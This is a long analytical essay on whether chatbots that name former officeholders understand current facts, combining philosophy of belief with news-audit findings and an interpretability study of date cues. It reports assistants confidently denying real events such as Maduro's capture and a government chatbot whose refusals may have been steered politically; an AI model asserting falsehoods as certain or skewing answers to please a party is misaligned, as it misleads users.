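### Whether the parts of a thought recombine

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on having thoughts at all, which he called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad. The underlying idea is that thoughts have parts, which a thinker can use again in other thoughts.

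In text from 2024, Biden is the president and Trump is a former president. Swapping the names gives the situation after January 2025, so a system that could think both of the old thoughts should be able to think the new ones. But the constraint is about what a thinker can entertain, which requires much less than believing it or saying it if asked. Anyone can entertain the thought that Harris won the 2024 election without believing it. A chatbot that names Biden therefore has not violated the constraint. The corrected chatbot and the inconsistent chatbot both produce the new combination when they name Trump. If nothing ever followed from the inconsistent chatbot's sentence, though, there would be little reason to think that the sentence expressed a thought about Trump and the presidency.

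A failure to recombine would look different from a stale answer. A system might handle "Biden is president" and "Dolly Parton is a singer" but be unable to say, however a user words the question, who would command the armed forces if Dolly Parton were president. This would suggest that the system's use of "is president" is tied to a few names, as in a stock phrase, and that it has no general concept of a president. It would also cast doubt on the system's correct answers, which a stale answer alone does not do.

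*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) summarises a similar argument about sentences by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. People who understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and took it as evidence that the mind builds its representations out of reusable parts. The recent US presidency provides an unusual pair in which both sentences are true, since Biden succeeded Trump in 2021 and Trump succeeded Biden in 2025. A system that can make sense of only one of them has a problem with the relation "succeeded", which more facts would not fix. Calderon and colleagues' models had a milder problem, in that they could recall some facts in only one direction.

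Few people can make sense of every combination of the concepts they have, so some philosophers have weakened the constraint. *The generality of particular thought* argues against the strong version and defends one that covers only some reasonable range of names and properties. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) credits a simple learning program with concepts because it can apply each of them to several objects, and cites Peter Carruthers's view that such partial recombination is enough for conceptual thought. By the weaker standard, a chatbot could fail to make sense of "Dolly Parton is president" and still have a concept of the presidency. Success at combining concepts also shows little unless the system can draw inferences from the result, since a ten-line program can put any name in front of "is president".

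### Divided beliefs

David Lewis writes in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982) that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into parts, that different parts guided him in different situations, and that the whole set never guided him at once. Philosophers call this fragmentation. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he corrected his beliefs.

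The case interested him as a logician, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, and he plainly did not believe everything. He proposed that a statement is true according to an inconsistent body of information if it is true according to some consistent fragment of it. A and B can then each be true according to the whole even if "A and B" is not. If a chatbot can be said to have beliefs, which is disputed, his proposal fits the inconsistent chatbot closely. In one fragment Trump is president, in another Biden is about to sign the bill, and no fragment contains both. The corrected chatbot has an older fragment that the plain question calls up and a newer one that the date calls up.

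In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argues that to have beliefs at all, a creature must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are apparently appropriate. Requiring it to infer everything that follows from its beliefs would be too demanding. Even a computer that checked each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton would need over twenty billion years to test 138 independent beliefs for consistency. Requiring no inferences would be too lenient, because a belief from which nothing was ever inferred would play no part in its owner's reasoning. One mistake about a veto is therefore compatible with believing that Trump is president. If the inconsistent chatbot never inferred anything from Trump's being president, in any conversation, it would not meet Cherniak's condition for believing it.

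More recent work concentrates on the circumstances in which a mind can get at what it has. Most people who try to think of an English word ending in "mt" are stuck for a while, although they know the word "dreamt" and would read it without trouble. Did they have the information? For reading, yes, but not for solving the puzzle. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, conclude that a list of the information someone possesses cannot account for her behaviour unless it also specifies when she can reach it. The published version of *Fragmentation and Information Access* represents a mental state by an "access table", a function that pairs each purpose with the batch of information available for it. For the two chatbots, part of the table might look like this:

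| Question | Corrected chatbot | Inconsistent chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the president? | Biden | Trump |
| It is March 2025. Who is the president? | Trump | Trump |
| Who will sign the bill? | Biden | Biden |
| It is March 2025. Who will sign the bill? | Trump, if the connection is sound | Biden |

The question "Does it know that Trump is president?" then has no single answer for either chatbot. The corrected chatbot has the information available when a question includes a date. The inconsistent one can use it to name the president but not to work out what he will do.

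Eric Schwitzgebel is more willing to leave the matter unsettled. He thinks that believing something means having most of a cluster of dispositions, such as to say it, act on it, infer things from it, and be surprised if it turns out false. Someone who has only part of the cluster is in between believing and not believing, and there need be no hidden fact that settles which. One of his examples is an absent-minded driver who has learned that a bridge on his way to work is closed but heads for it as usual the next time he sets out. The inconsistent chatbot resembles this driver. The corrected chatbot is also in between until the user supplies the date, but it lacks different dispositions. Schwitzgebel's cluster includes conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, so his account applies only partly to chatbots.

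### Can fragmentation excuse any failure?

Critics who complain that auxiliary factors can excuse any failure will also say that fragments can. An access table with one row for each question fits any behaviour, because it only lists the answers.

The defender can reply by committing to a short table in advance. Its two rows might match undated questions with older facts and dated questions with newer ones. For fifty offices, this table predicts a hundred answers, with an old name for each undated question and a new name for each dated one. It also predicts that an irrelevant addition of the same length, such as "Please answer in a full sentence", will not produce the new name. The cue must not contain that name, or the model could copy it. If the date produced the new name for 45 of the fifty offices and the irrelevant addition did so for two, the results would be hard to explain unless the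 model already had the newer facts. If no cue produced the new names, the defender would have no evidence of another fragment, and a knowledge gap would be the simpler explanation.

The natural cue for the inconsistent chatbot is a reminder of its own answer, such as "You just named Trump as president, so who will sign the bill?" *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops a theory in which successive batches of "obvious" logical information become available as a thinker's attention shifts. On this theory, a reminder that directs attention to the missing step should produce the right name. If the chatbot still answers Biden, poor access to the information is no longer a plausible explanation.

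Even in people, fragmentation does not explain every failure to draw a conclusion. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the case of a bad chess player who chooses the worse of two moves. On the fragmentation account, the part of his mind that made the choice must have lacked either the rules or the position of the pieces. But he had both in mind and still chose badly. Schwarz agrees that such a player has a problem of access and not of ignorance, but he calls the picture of separately stored fragments "still a crude simplification". His objection bears on Meta AI's reply, which put the old name and the news side by side. It is difficult to argue that the news was in a part of the system that the question could not reach. (He has a further objection that applies to chess and mathematics but not to presidents. It is a necessary truth that one move is better than another in a given position,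 so every fragment already contains it.)

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach, in which the limit lies in how a thinker processes the representations it has. If the problem is a division among facts, the right cue should help at once, whereas if the problem is processing, more steps of reasoning should help without any new cue. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the facts their models could not recall, which fits the processing approach at least as well as fragmentation.

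### Concepts, facts and principles

The accounts so far were made for people. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer one for language models, based on what researchers have found about their internal workings. They assume, as Kvanvig and Grimm do, that to understand is to apprehend connections, so their conclusions are not independent support for that view. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

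Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a "feature" (a direction in the model's internal activity) that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Understanding of the state of the world connects such features through facts that could have been different, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco. Principled understanding replaces many memorised cases with a single procedure, as the small networks trained on clock arithmetic eventually did.

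A stale answer bears most directly on understanding of the state of the world. A chatbot that names Biden as president in March 2025 has not confused a president with a mayor, or Biden with someone else, so it seems to have the right concepts. It may also understand the relevant principles, such as how elections and succession work. Its error is to link a person to an office at the wrong time. Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding the state of the world depends on connections that exist in the actual world, so a false link is a defect in that tier of understanding, but it can leave the other two tiers intact.

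Within this tier they separate static understanding, which is fixed in the weights during training, from dynamic understanding, which a model updates as it reads. Their example of the latter is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, whose internal activity tracks the board as the pieces change colour. They warn against reading too much into this example, since the world is open-ended, unlike a board with 64 squares.

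Beckmann and Queloz also suggest how a date might affect a static fact. A feature for the year 1900 could suppress the usual link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, because the bridge did not yet exist. Similarly, a feature for March 2025 could suppress the link from the presidency to Biden and leave the one to Trump. They know of no test of this hypothesis, although there is evidence that models have features for time. If the hypothesis is right, the corrected chatbot has stored both facts properly and lacks only the date needed to select between them. The inconsistent chatbot has the new link but fails to connect it with other facts. If it made the same mistake with every office, the fault would probably be in its principled understanding, because the chatbot would lack the rule that whoever holds an office has its powers.

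Grimm might well object that the middle tier counts too much as understanding, because a single link between Marie Curie and physics is knowledge at best, and a printed table of names and professions contains the same link. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the link in a model joins two concepts that the model also uses elsewhere, while the table contains only words. But if Grimm is right, a stale answer to the plain question is evidence about the system's knowledge at best, not its understanding.

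They observe that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run in parallel with little central control. Some recite memorised text, some are rough shortcuts, and others carry out general procedures. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 used one pathway that made sports in general more probable and another that led from the name to basketball. In one experiment they report, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for a few inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. Its memory for particular facts was thus partly separate from its ability to reason, which makes it more plausible that a system could have a stale fact and still reason well.

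The same mixture is a reason to be cautious about good answers. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the premises sound, can override it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model used general principles or many shortcuts. The inconsistent chatbot's correct answer to the plain question, for example, could have come from either.

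The accounts give the following verdicts on the two chatbots:

| Account | Corrected chatbot | Inconsistent chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kvanvig: grasp of connections, no false central beliefs | May understand the presidency, but not current politics until it has the date | Does not understand, because it misses the connection |
| Grimm: anticipating the effects of a change | Understands if its other answers change with the name | Does not understand this part of the subject |
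| Elgin: a network that responds to evidence | May understand, if it can endorse its commitments | Does not understand, because simple inferences fail |
| Evans: recombining the parts of thoughts | No violation | No clear violation, but doubtful if nothing follows from its sentence |
| Lewis: divided belief | The date calls up the newer fragment | Has both beliefs, in different fragments |
| Cherniak: some appropriate inferences | Can count as believing the newer fact | Can count as believing it only if it draws some other consequences |
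| Elga and Rayo: information for a purpose | Has the fact for dated questions | Has the fact for naming, not for inference |
| Schwitzgebel: a cluster of dispositions | In between until it has the date | In between |
| Beckmann and Queloz: three tiers | Facts about the world stored, but not selected without the date | Facts about the world poorly connected; perhaps a principle missing |

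## What deployed chatbots have got wrong

Broadcasters and fact-checkers have tested commercial chatbots on current affairs since late 2024, and most of their reports include examples of outdated answers. When a chatbot names the wrong officeholder, the error can come from the model's weights, the system prompt, the search tool or the routing step.

### The broadcasters' audits

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a search service built on language models, questions about the news. Its journalists assessed 362 answers. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a news report, they found significant issues in 51% of the answers, and factual errors in 19% of those that cited BBC content. ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, five months after he lost a general election. Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland,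 though accounts differ on which assistant made that mistake. Sturgeon had left office in March 2023, and two other people had held the post since.

The BBC repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and they published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

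That 45% includes problems other than factual errors. The most common was sourcing, which had significant issues in 31% of answers, often because the cited page did not support the claim. Significant accuracy issues, which include altered and invented quotations, appeared in 20% of answers. The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common issues, so outdated answers account for some of that 20%.

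Deployed chatbots have made several errors about who holds office. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. At the end of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor about three weeks after he left office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO about eight months after he left that post. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result instead of the result of the election held the previous month.

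Two of the core questions are useful to compare because each asks for a single number. Journalists found significant issues, excluding problems with sourcing, in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. The number of host countries had been fixed for years, but the reported death toll rose for weeks, so news stories published at different times gave different figures. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different times, which would produce this pattern even if the model read each article correctly.

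The BBC's own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid or business versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

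### The same question on different days

An audit that asks each question only once cannot show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact designed a benchmark to test this. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports on 22 questions that staff put to leading models every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five scoring criteria was timeliness, which covers whether an answer is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.

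Many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. In a handful of cases, their answers were clearly inconsistent over time or when a question was worded differently.

Both sides of the argument about understanding can cite such inconsistency as evidence. If the company did not replace the model in between, a chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday had the means to answer correctly on Sunday too, because its weights had not changed. This supports those who distinguish competence from performance. Marcus, however, expects such inconsistency from a system without a stable world model, as when a chatbot calls an actor British one day and American the next. But his explanation assumes that the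 variation comes from the model. In a chatbot with search, it may come from the pages the chatbot finds, or from whether it searches at all.

The US government's chatbot shows how much can vary outside the model. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and answers from about 29,000 government websites. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 election on the first day, it replied that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began to refuse the question as political.

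Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that at about 9:15 the following morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who won in 2020. It told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, and was telling Lotz the same by the time the article appeared. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered several harmless explanations. The question might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers could depend on chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently. Some users might also have received saved answers, which the site keeps for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for evaluating AI, agreed that chance could explain the differences, but added that the site's guardrails could be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. Outsiders can't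 tell which explanation is right without seeing the site's configuration.

If a chatbot answers questions about the 2020 election on Tuesday, refuses them on Wednesday morning and answers them again that afternoon, the refusal doesn't show that it had stopped understanding the election. Refusals are an extreme case, but the same caution applies when a chatbot gives the correct name in some answers and not in others.

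America.gov also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a year after Trump signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War. The answer may have followed the law, because the order introduced the new name as a secondary title and could not by itself replace the one Congress had given the department. It could also have been a stale answer, made more likely by thousands of older government pages that use the original name.

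### When search fails

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit meant to find the causes of errors as well as count them. On each of 14 days in February 2026, researchers wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's stories for each of six regional BBC News services, in six languages. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots. The stories were hours old, so no model could have learned the answers in training, and the audit in effect tested search and reading.

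Most of the chatbots did well. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. When the researchers asked the questions without giving a list of options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. The researchers had three language models sort these errors into eight categories. In the largest category, with 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had not found a sufficiently relevant page. In the second largest, with 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same theme with different facts. For instance, one question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and it answered 10%. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

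Accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Stanford HAI says the models read Hindi fluently, so it rejects poor understanding of the language as the explanation, though the wrong answers alone might suggest it. The models' search tools returned English pages, and English Wikipedia was the site they cited most often in answers to Hindi questions.

The audit also contains evidence that weakens the case for language models. Over four days, the researchers changed one detail in each of the US and Canadian questions so that it rested on a false premise. Four of the strongest models, which had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Some models flagged the false detail and still chose the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro did this in at least 25% of cases, since it flagged the detail in 80% but answered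 only 55% correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly, did so in at least 32%.

A model that flags an error in its reasoning and then answers as if it had not is failing to use information it has. Copilot did something similar when it named Francis as the current pope and then added, "He died on April 21, 2025". But a model that recognises a detail as false may not know the correct one, whereas Copilot needed only the date of death to conclude that Francis was no longer pope.

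### The denial of Maduro's capture

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. CJR quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen" and then denied any invasion. Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right. He treats the two denials as a sign that language models lack a world model they can revise.

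The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Its training text therefore did not include the capture, so it cannot be faulted for failing to use something it had learned. Even a system that understood Venezuelan politics very well would not have known about the capture if it had the same cutoff.

Perplexity's answer disputes the "premise" of the question, so the user had evidently taken the capture for granted. A critic could say that this told the chatbot about it, but a claim in a user's question is weaker evidence than a fact on a reliable page. People often put false claims to chatbots, and the Stanford researchers marked models down for going along with them. Without searching, a model cannot tell an invented invasion from a real one that happened after its cutoff.

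Wired called the denials "expected behavior" for models with a cutoff. CJR disagrees because companies advertise live search as the cure for this problem, and it calls the failure to search a "product defect". CJR's argument is stronger, since ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching. Perplexity's explanation also points to a fault in handling the question. Its spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computation to it.

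The confidence of the denials is a separate fault, and more interesting for the question of understanding. Someone who came home after sixteen months without news and heard that Maduro was in American custody would probably say "I hadn't heard that". ChatGPT treated the absence of the event from its training text as proof that it had not happened. If the prompt included the date, the model had the information to avoid this mistake, so its answer counts against its grasp of its own position in time but is weak evidence about its grasp of Venezuela. Perplexity accurately said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but the rest of its reply gave the user no reason to take the date as a warning.

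Training may explain some of this confidence. The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI's argument that training and testing reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. In their own study, the assistants refused only about 0.5% of questions (17 of 3,113), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that a model has a firm view. The same model might have recognised its ignorance if a user had asked how recent its information was.

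Gemini made a similar denial that is harder to excuse. The broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told Yle that "NASA astronauts have not been stuck in space" and suggested the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave RTP much the same answer, with no sources. The delay had been in the news since the summer of 2024, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025, so its training text very probably covered the story. The Maduro denial has had more attention, but this one is the better example of a model failing to use a fact that was probably in its training text.

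### Putting the answer in the prompt

Developers have tried several remedies. In its early measures for election questions, Anthropic wanted Claude to mention its training cutoff and send users to authoritative sources. For the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes web search and a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information for voters. These measures give the user or the model a better source to consult, but they do not change the model's stored knowledge.

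The more direct remedy is to write the missing fact into the system prompt, as Anthropic did when it told Claude that Trump was president. In one of its later prompts, Anthropic describes a suspension connected with US export controls that happened after the model's training cutoff. It tells Claude to confirm the events if a user asks, and adds that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". It also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search, because things may have changed again. Anthropic presumably added the words about denial because it thought a model might otherwise deny unfamiliar news, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro.

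When such a line works, it suggests that the model lacked the information and could use it when told. This is only modest evidence of understanding, since the model may have just copied the name.

The remedy is also limited, because no company can list every minister, mayor and football coach, and the correction lasts only as long as the prompt is there. Anthropic notes that its published system prompts apply to its own website and apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The same model could therefore give the right president in Anthropic's app and the wrong one in another company's product.

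Marcus requires a world model to be updatable, and whether stating a current fact in the prompt meets that requirement depends on what counts as the system. The model's weights have not changed, and it needs the same reminder at the start of every conversation. The chatbot as a whole has been updated, but an employee had to do it by editing a text file. A defender can answer that people also consult calendars and newspapers, though a person who hears once who is president usually remembers it.

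### Sorting the failures by cause

The reported failures fall under five causes, and a single answer can have more than one of them.

| Cause | Reported cases | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event came after the training cutoff | ChatGPT on Maduro; the three assistants on Pope Francis | Strong: the raid was hours old, and Leo XIV had been pope for about three weeks |
| The chatbot did not search | ChatGPT on Maduro; perhaps Gemini on the astronauts | Good for Maduro, because a search produced the right answer two days later; weaker for Gemini, which merely cited nothing |
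| It found an outdated page | Copilot on a bird flu vaccine | Strong: the cited page shows its age |
| It found the right page but did not use it | Copilot on Pope Francis; Gemini on Trump's re-election | Fairly good, if the chatbot really drew on the page it cited |
| The weights favoured the older fact | Perhaps Copilot on Nicola Sturgeon, or Gemini on the astronauts | No confirmed case |

An outdated page is the easiest cause of error to establish. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. A person who trusted the same article without checking the date would make the same mistake.

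The fourth cause fits Marcus's argument best, because the system had received the correct information. In May 2025 Gemini described Trump's re-election to Radio France as still only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis both for the claim that he was pope and for the date of his death. Much like the inconsistent chatbot, it made two statements without drawing the inference from one to the other. Under the assumptions used earlier for a system that fails even when given the new fact, an answer like this should substantially change one's opinion, at least about whether the system understood the matter it was asked about.

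Two things weaken these cases. First, a citation does not prove that the chatbot used the page. When ChatGPT named Francis as pope, it added that he was elected in March 2013 and cited the Wikipedia article on the broadcaster Yle, which does not contain that information. Second, the Stanford audit suggests that chatbots rarely fail to use the right page once they have it, at least when early-2026 models choose from a list. The EBU and BBC picked their examples to illustrate kinds of error, so they do not show how common each kind was.

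The last row of the table matters most to the claim that chatbots fail to use what they have learned, and outside observers cannot fill it in. They can count how often a chatbot gives an old name, record how confidently it does so and check whether it gives the same name the next day, but none of this shows whether the newer name was stored. When Copilot gave its answer about Sturgeon, she had been out of office for 21 months, long enough for her successors to appear in the training text of a model in use at the end of 2024. But the BBC's records do not show which model Copilot was running, and the name could equally have come from an old article that its search tool found. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to know the model, turn search off and ask about the same office again with a date in the question.

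## Prompting experiments: whether the newer fact is missing or passed over

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues ran this kind of test to find out whether a model that favours a former office-holder lacks the newer fact or fails to recall it. They used four models whose weights anyone can download, without search or a system prompt, so the names could come only from stored knowledge.

### One handover, two questions

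The test cases come from Wikidata, a public database in which volunteers record who held a post and when. A program collected consecutive holders of five kinds of post: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. It kept handovers between 2010 and 2024 in which the earlier holder had served at least 180 days and any gap or overlap between the two terms lasted at most 60 days. This left 8,746 handovers, of which only 183 involve heads of state and 3,583 involve heads of government, a category that includes regional governors. A program had checked the dates, but nobody had yet finished checking a sample by hand.

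Each handover had two questions. The undated one has the form "Who is the head of state of France?" The dated one adds a date from the newer holder's term and changes the tense, as in "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The researchers supplied both holders' names and computed the probability each model assigned to each, so the models did not have to write an answer. A long name has more tokens, which lowers its total probability, so the researchers compared the average log-probability per token.

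They define *parametric temporal conflict* by two inequalities ("parametric" refers to the model's weights, or parameters):

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

Here q is the undated question and c is the date cue. The first inequality is the condition for a stale answer, and the second requires the date to reverse the order by a wide margin, although any margin was enough in the actual counts. The researchers also excluded facts that a model barely knew. They treated a fact as missing from a model if the newer name's average log-probability was below −3 when the question was dated, which is about 5% per token (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

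One of the records is the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande, who became president of France in May 2012. The probabilities below are invented to show how the test works, and treat each name as a single token:

| Question | Sarkozy | Hollande |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the head of state of France? | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| As of 2013, who was the head of state of France? | 0.08 | 0.45 |

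Sarkozy is the more probable answer without the date and Hollande is with it, so both inequalities hold. The logarithm of 0.45 is −0.8, well above −3, so this model has a conflict. If the dated question had instead given Hollande 0.02 and Sarkozy 0.01, the order would still be right, but the logarithm of 0.02 is −3.9, so the researchers would count the fact as missing. If Sarkozy were more probable on both questions, there would be no conflict, either because the model had not stored Hollande's presidency or because adding the date had not prompted the model to give it.

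### How often the names conflict

The four models have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights and come from three developers.

| Model | Older name ahead, no date | Newer fact recoverable | Conflict, among recoverable facts | Conflicts that a date prefix resolves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% |
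| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% |

Without a date in the prompt, the models ranked the previous holder above the new one in 53% to 54% of all handovers, which is close to chance. Many of the posts are obscure, and a model with no information about either holder can only pick at random.

Conflict was most common for heads of state, appearing in 6.6% to 23.5% of those records, depending on the model. That was about two to three times the rate for the kind of post with the next highest rate. This is likely because two names can conflict only if the model has stored both, and people write more about presidents than about football coaches or company chairs.

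The models rarely showed conflicts on the same handovers. Of the 1,287 handovers that produced a conflict in at least one model before filtering, only six did so in all four. The two Qwen models share their training data, yet only 38 of the smaller one's 209 conflicts also appeared in the larger one. This counts against the idea that the older name wins only because it appears more often in the training text, since two models trained on the same text should then agree much more.

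The last column of the table shows results for a different date cue, a prefix such as "In 2013:" before the undated question. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact resolved only 15% to 42% of conflicts. Such an instruction cannot help much if the model has no information about which year is current.

### How far the recovery rate reaches

The researchers selected cases in which one date cue ("As of 2013, who was") put the newer name ahead, then tried a second cue ("In 2013:") on the same cases. The recovery rate of 61% to 81% therefore measures how often the two cues agree, not how often models know the newer fact when they favour the older one in general. The second cue failed in the other 19% to 39% of cases, so recall can depend even on how a date is worded.

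The results for all 8,746 handovers are much weaker. Where the older name led without a date, the "As of" question put the newer name ahead in only about 5% of cases for the smallest model and 14% for Llama. A knowledge gap may well explain the remaining cases.

The date also moved some answers in the wrong direction. Llama put the newer name ahead in 46.0% of handovers without a date and 50.5% with one. Adding the date moved the newer name ahead in 7.3% of handovers, so it must have moved the older name ahead in 2.8% (46.0 + 7.3 − 50.5). For the smallest model, these figures are 2.4% and 1.9%. A date from the newer holder's term gives no reason to switch to the older name, so switches in that direction are a rough measure of how much any rewording disturbs the answer. In the smallest model they are nearly as common as switches to the newer name, so many of its apparent conflicts could be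 effects of wording. The 5% filter probably removes some of these. In Mistral and Llama, switches to the newer name outnumber switches to the older one by more than two to one, which is better evidence that the date prompts the model to use something it has stored.

### Changing the answer from inside the model

Hossain and colleagues also intervened in the models' internal processing. A language model processes text in layers, and these models have 28 or 32. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. These numbers are the model's internal activity at that point.

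Their main technique, activation patching, copies activity from one run of the model into another. The researchers asked the model the dated question and saved one layer's activity at the last token of the prompt. They then asked the same model the undated question, replaced the activity at the matching point with the saved activity, and ran the remaining layers. Patching at the best layer put the newer name ahead in 72% to 85% of conflict cases, while patching in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect.

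This result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose only cases where the dated run favoured the newer name, and activity copied from a late layer carries much of the finished answer with it. In Llama, patching worked best at the last layer, where the copied activity almost completely determines the first token of the answer. Patching shows where in the network the date affects the answer, but the newer name could have come entirely from the dated run.

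The single-direction edit is better evidence on that point. For each kind of post, the researchers took the difference between the activity on dated and undated questions and averaged it over many conflicts. They then added this average, Δ, to the activity h on an undated question:

h′ = h + αΔ

The number α sets the strength of the edit. An average over many handovers contains little about any particular successor. So if the edit makes the model output Hollande's name, the name must come mostly from the model's weights.

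As a control, the researchers added a random direction of the same size. The averaged direction changed 62% of the answers in the larger Qwen model, compared with 18% for the random one, and 52% compared with 26% in the smaller Qwen model. The advantage was much smaller in Llama (38% against 31%) and Mistral (29% against 24%). The random direction should not contain any information about who followed whom, yet it changed 18% to 31% of the answers, so the two names were probably nearly tied in many conflicts.

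The edit is not a practical remedy. On posts not used to compute the direction, it resolved 32% to 54% of conflicts, but it also changed 15% to 22% of the answers that should have stayed the same. The researchers trained a detector to find conflicts in advance so that they could apply the edit only where needed, but the detector did little better than chance. Adding the year to the question worked better than the edit in all four models.

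### What an undated question asks

In the French example, neither Sarkozy nor Hollande is the current president. Emmanuel Macron succeeded Hollande in 2017, long before these models' training cutoffs. The test included every consecutive pair since 2010 that met its conditions, so some comparisons are between two former office-holders. A model that puts Sarkozy ahead of Hollande has the order of succession wrong, but it might still answer "Macron" if it could choose any name. The researchers also counted Roberto De Zerbi as the correct newer name for coach of the football club Shakhtar Donetsk, a post he left in 2022.

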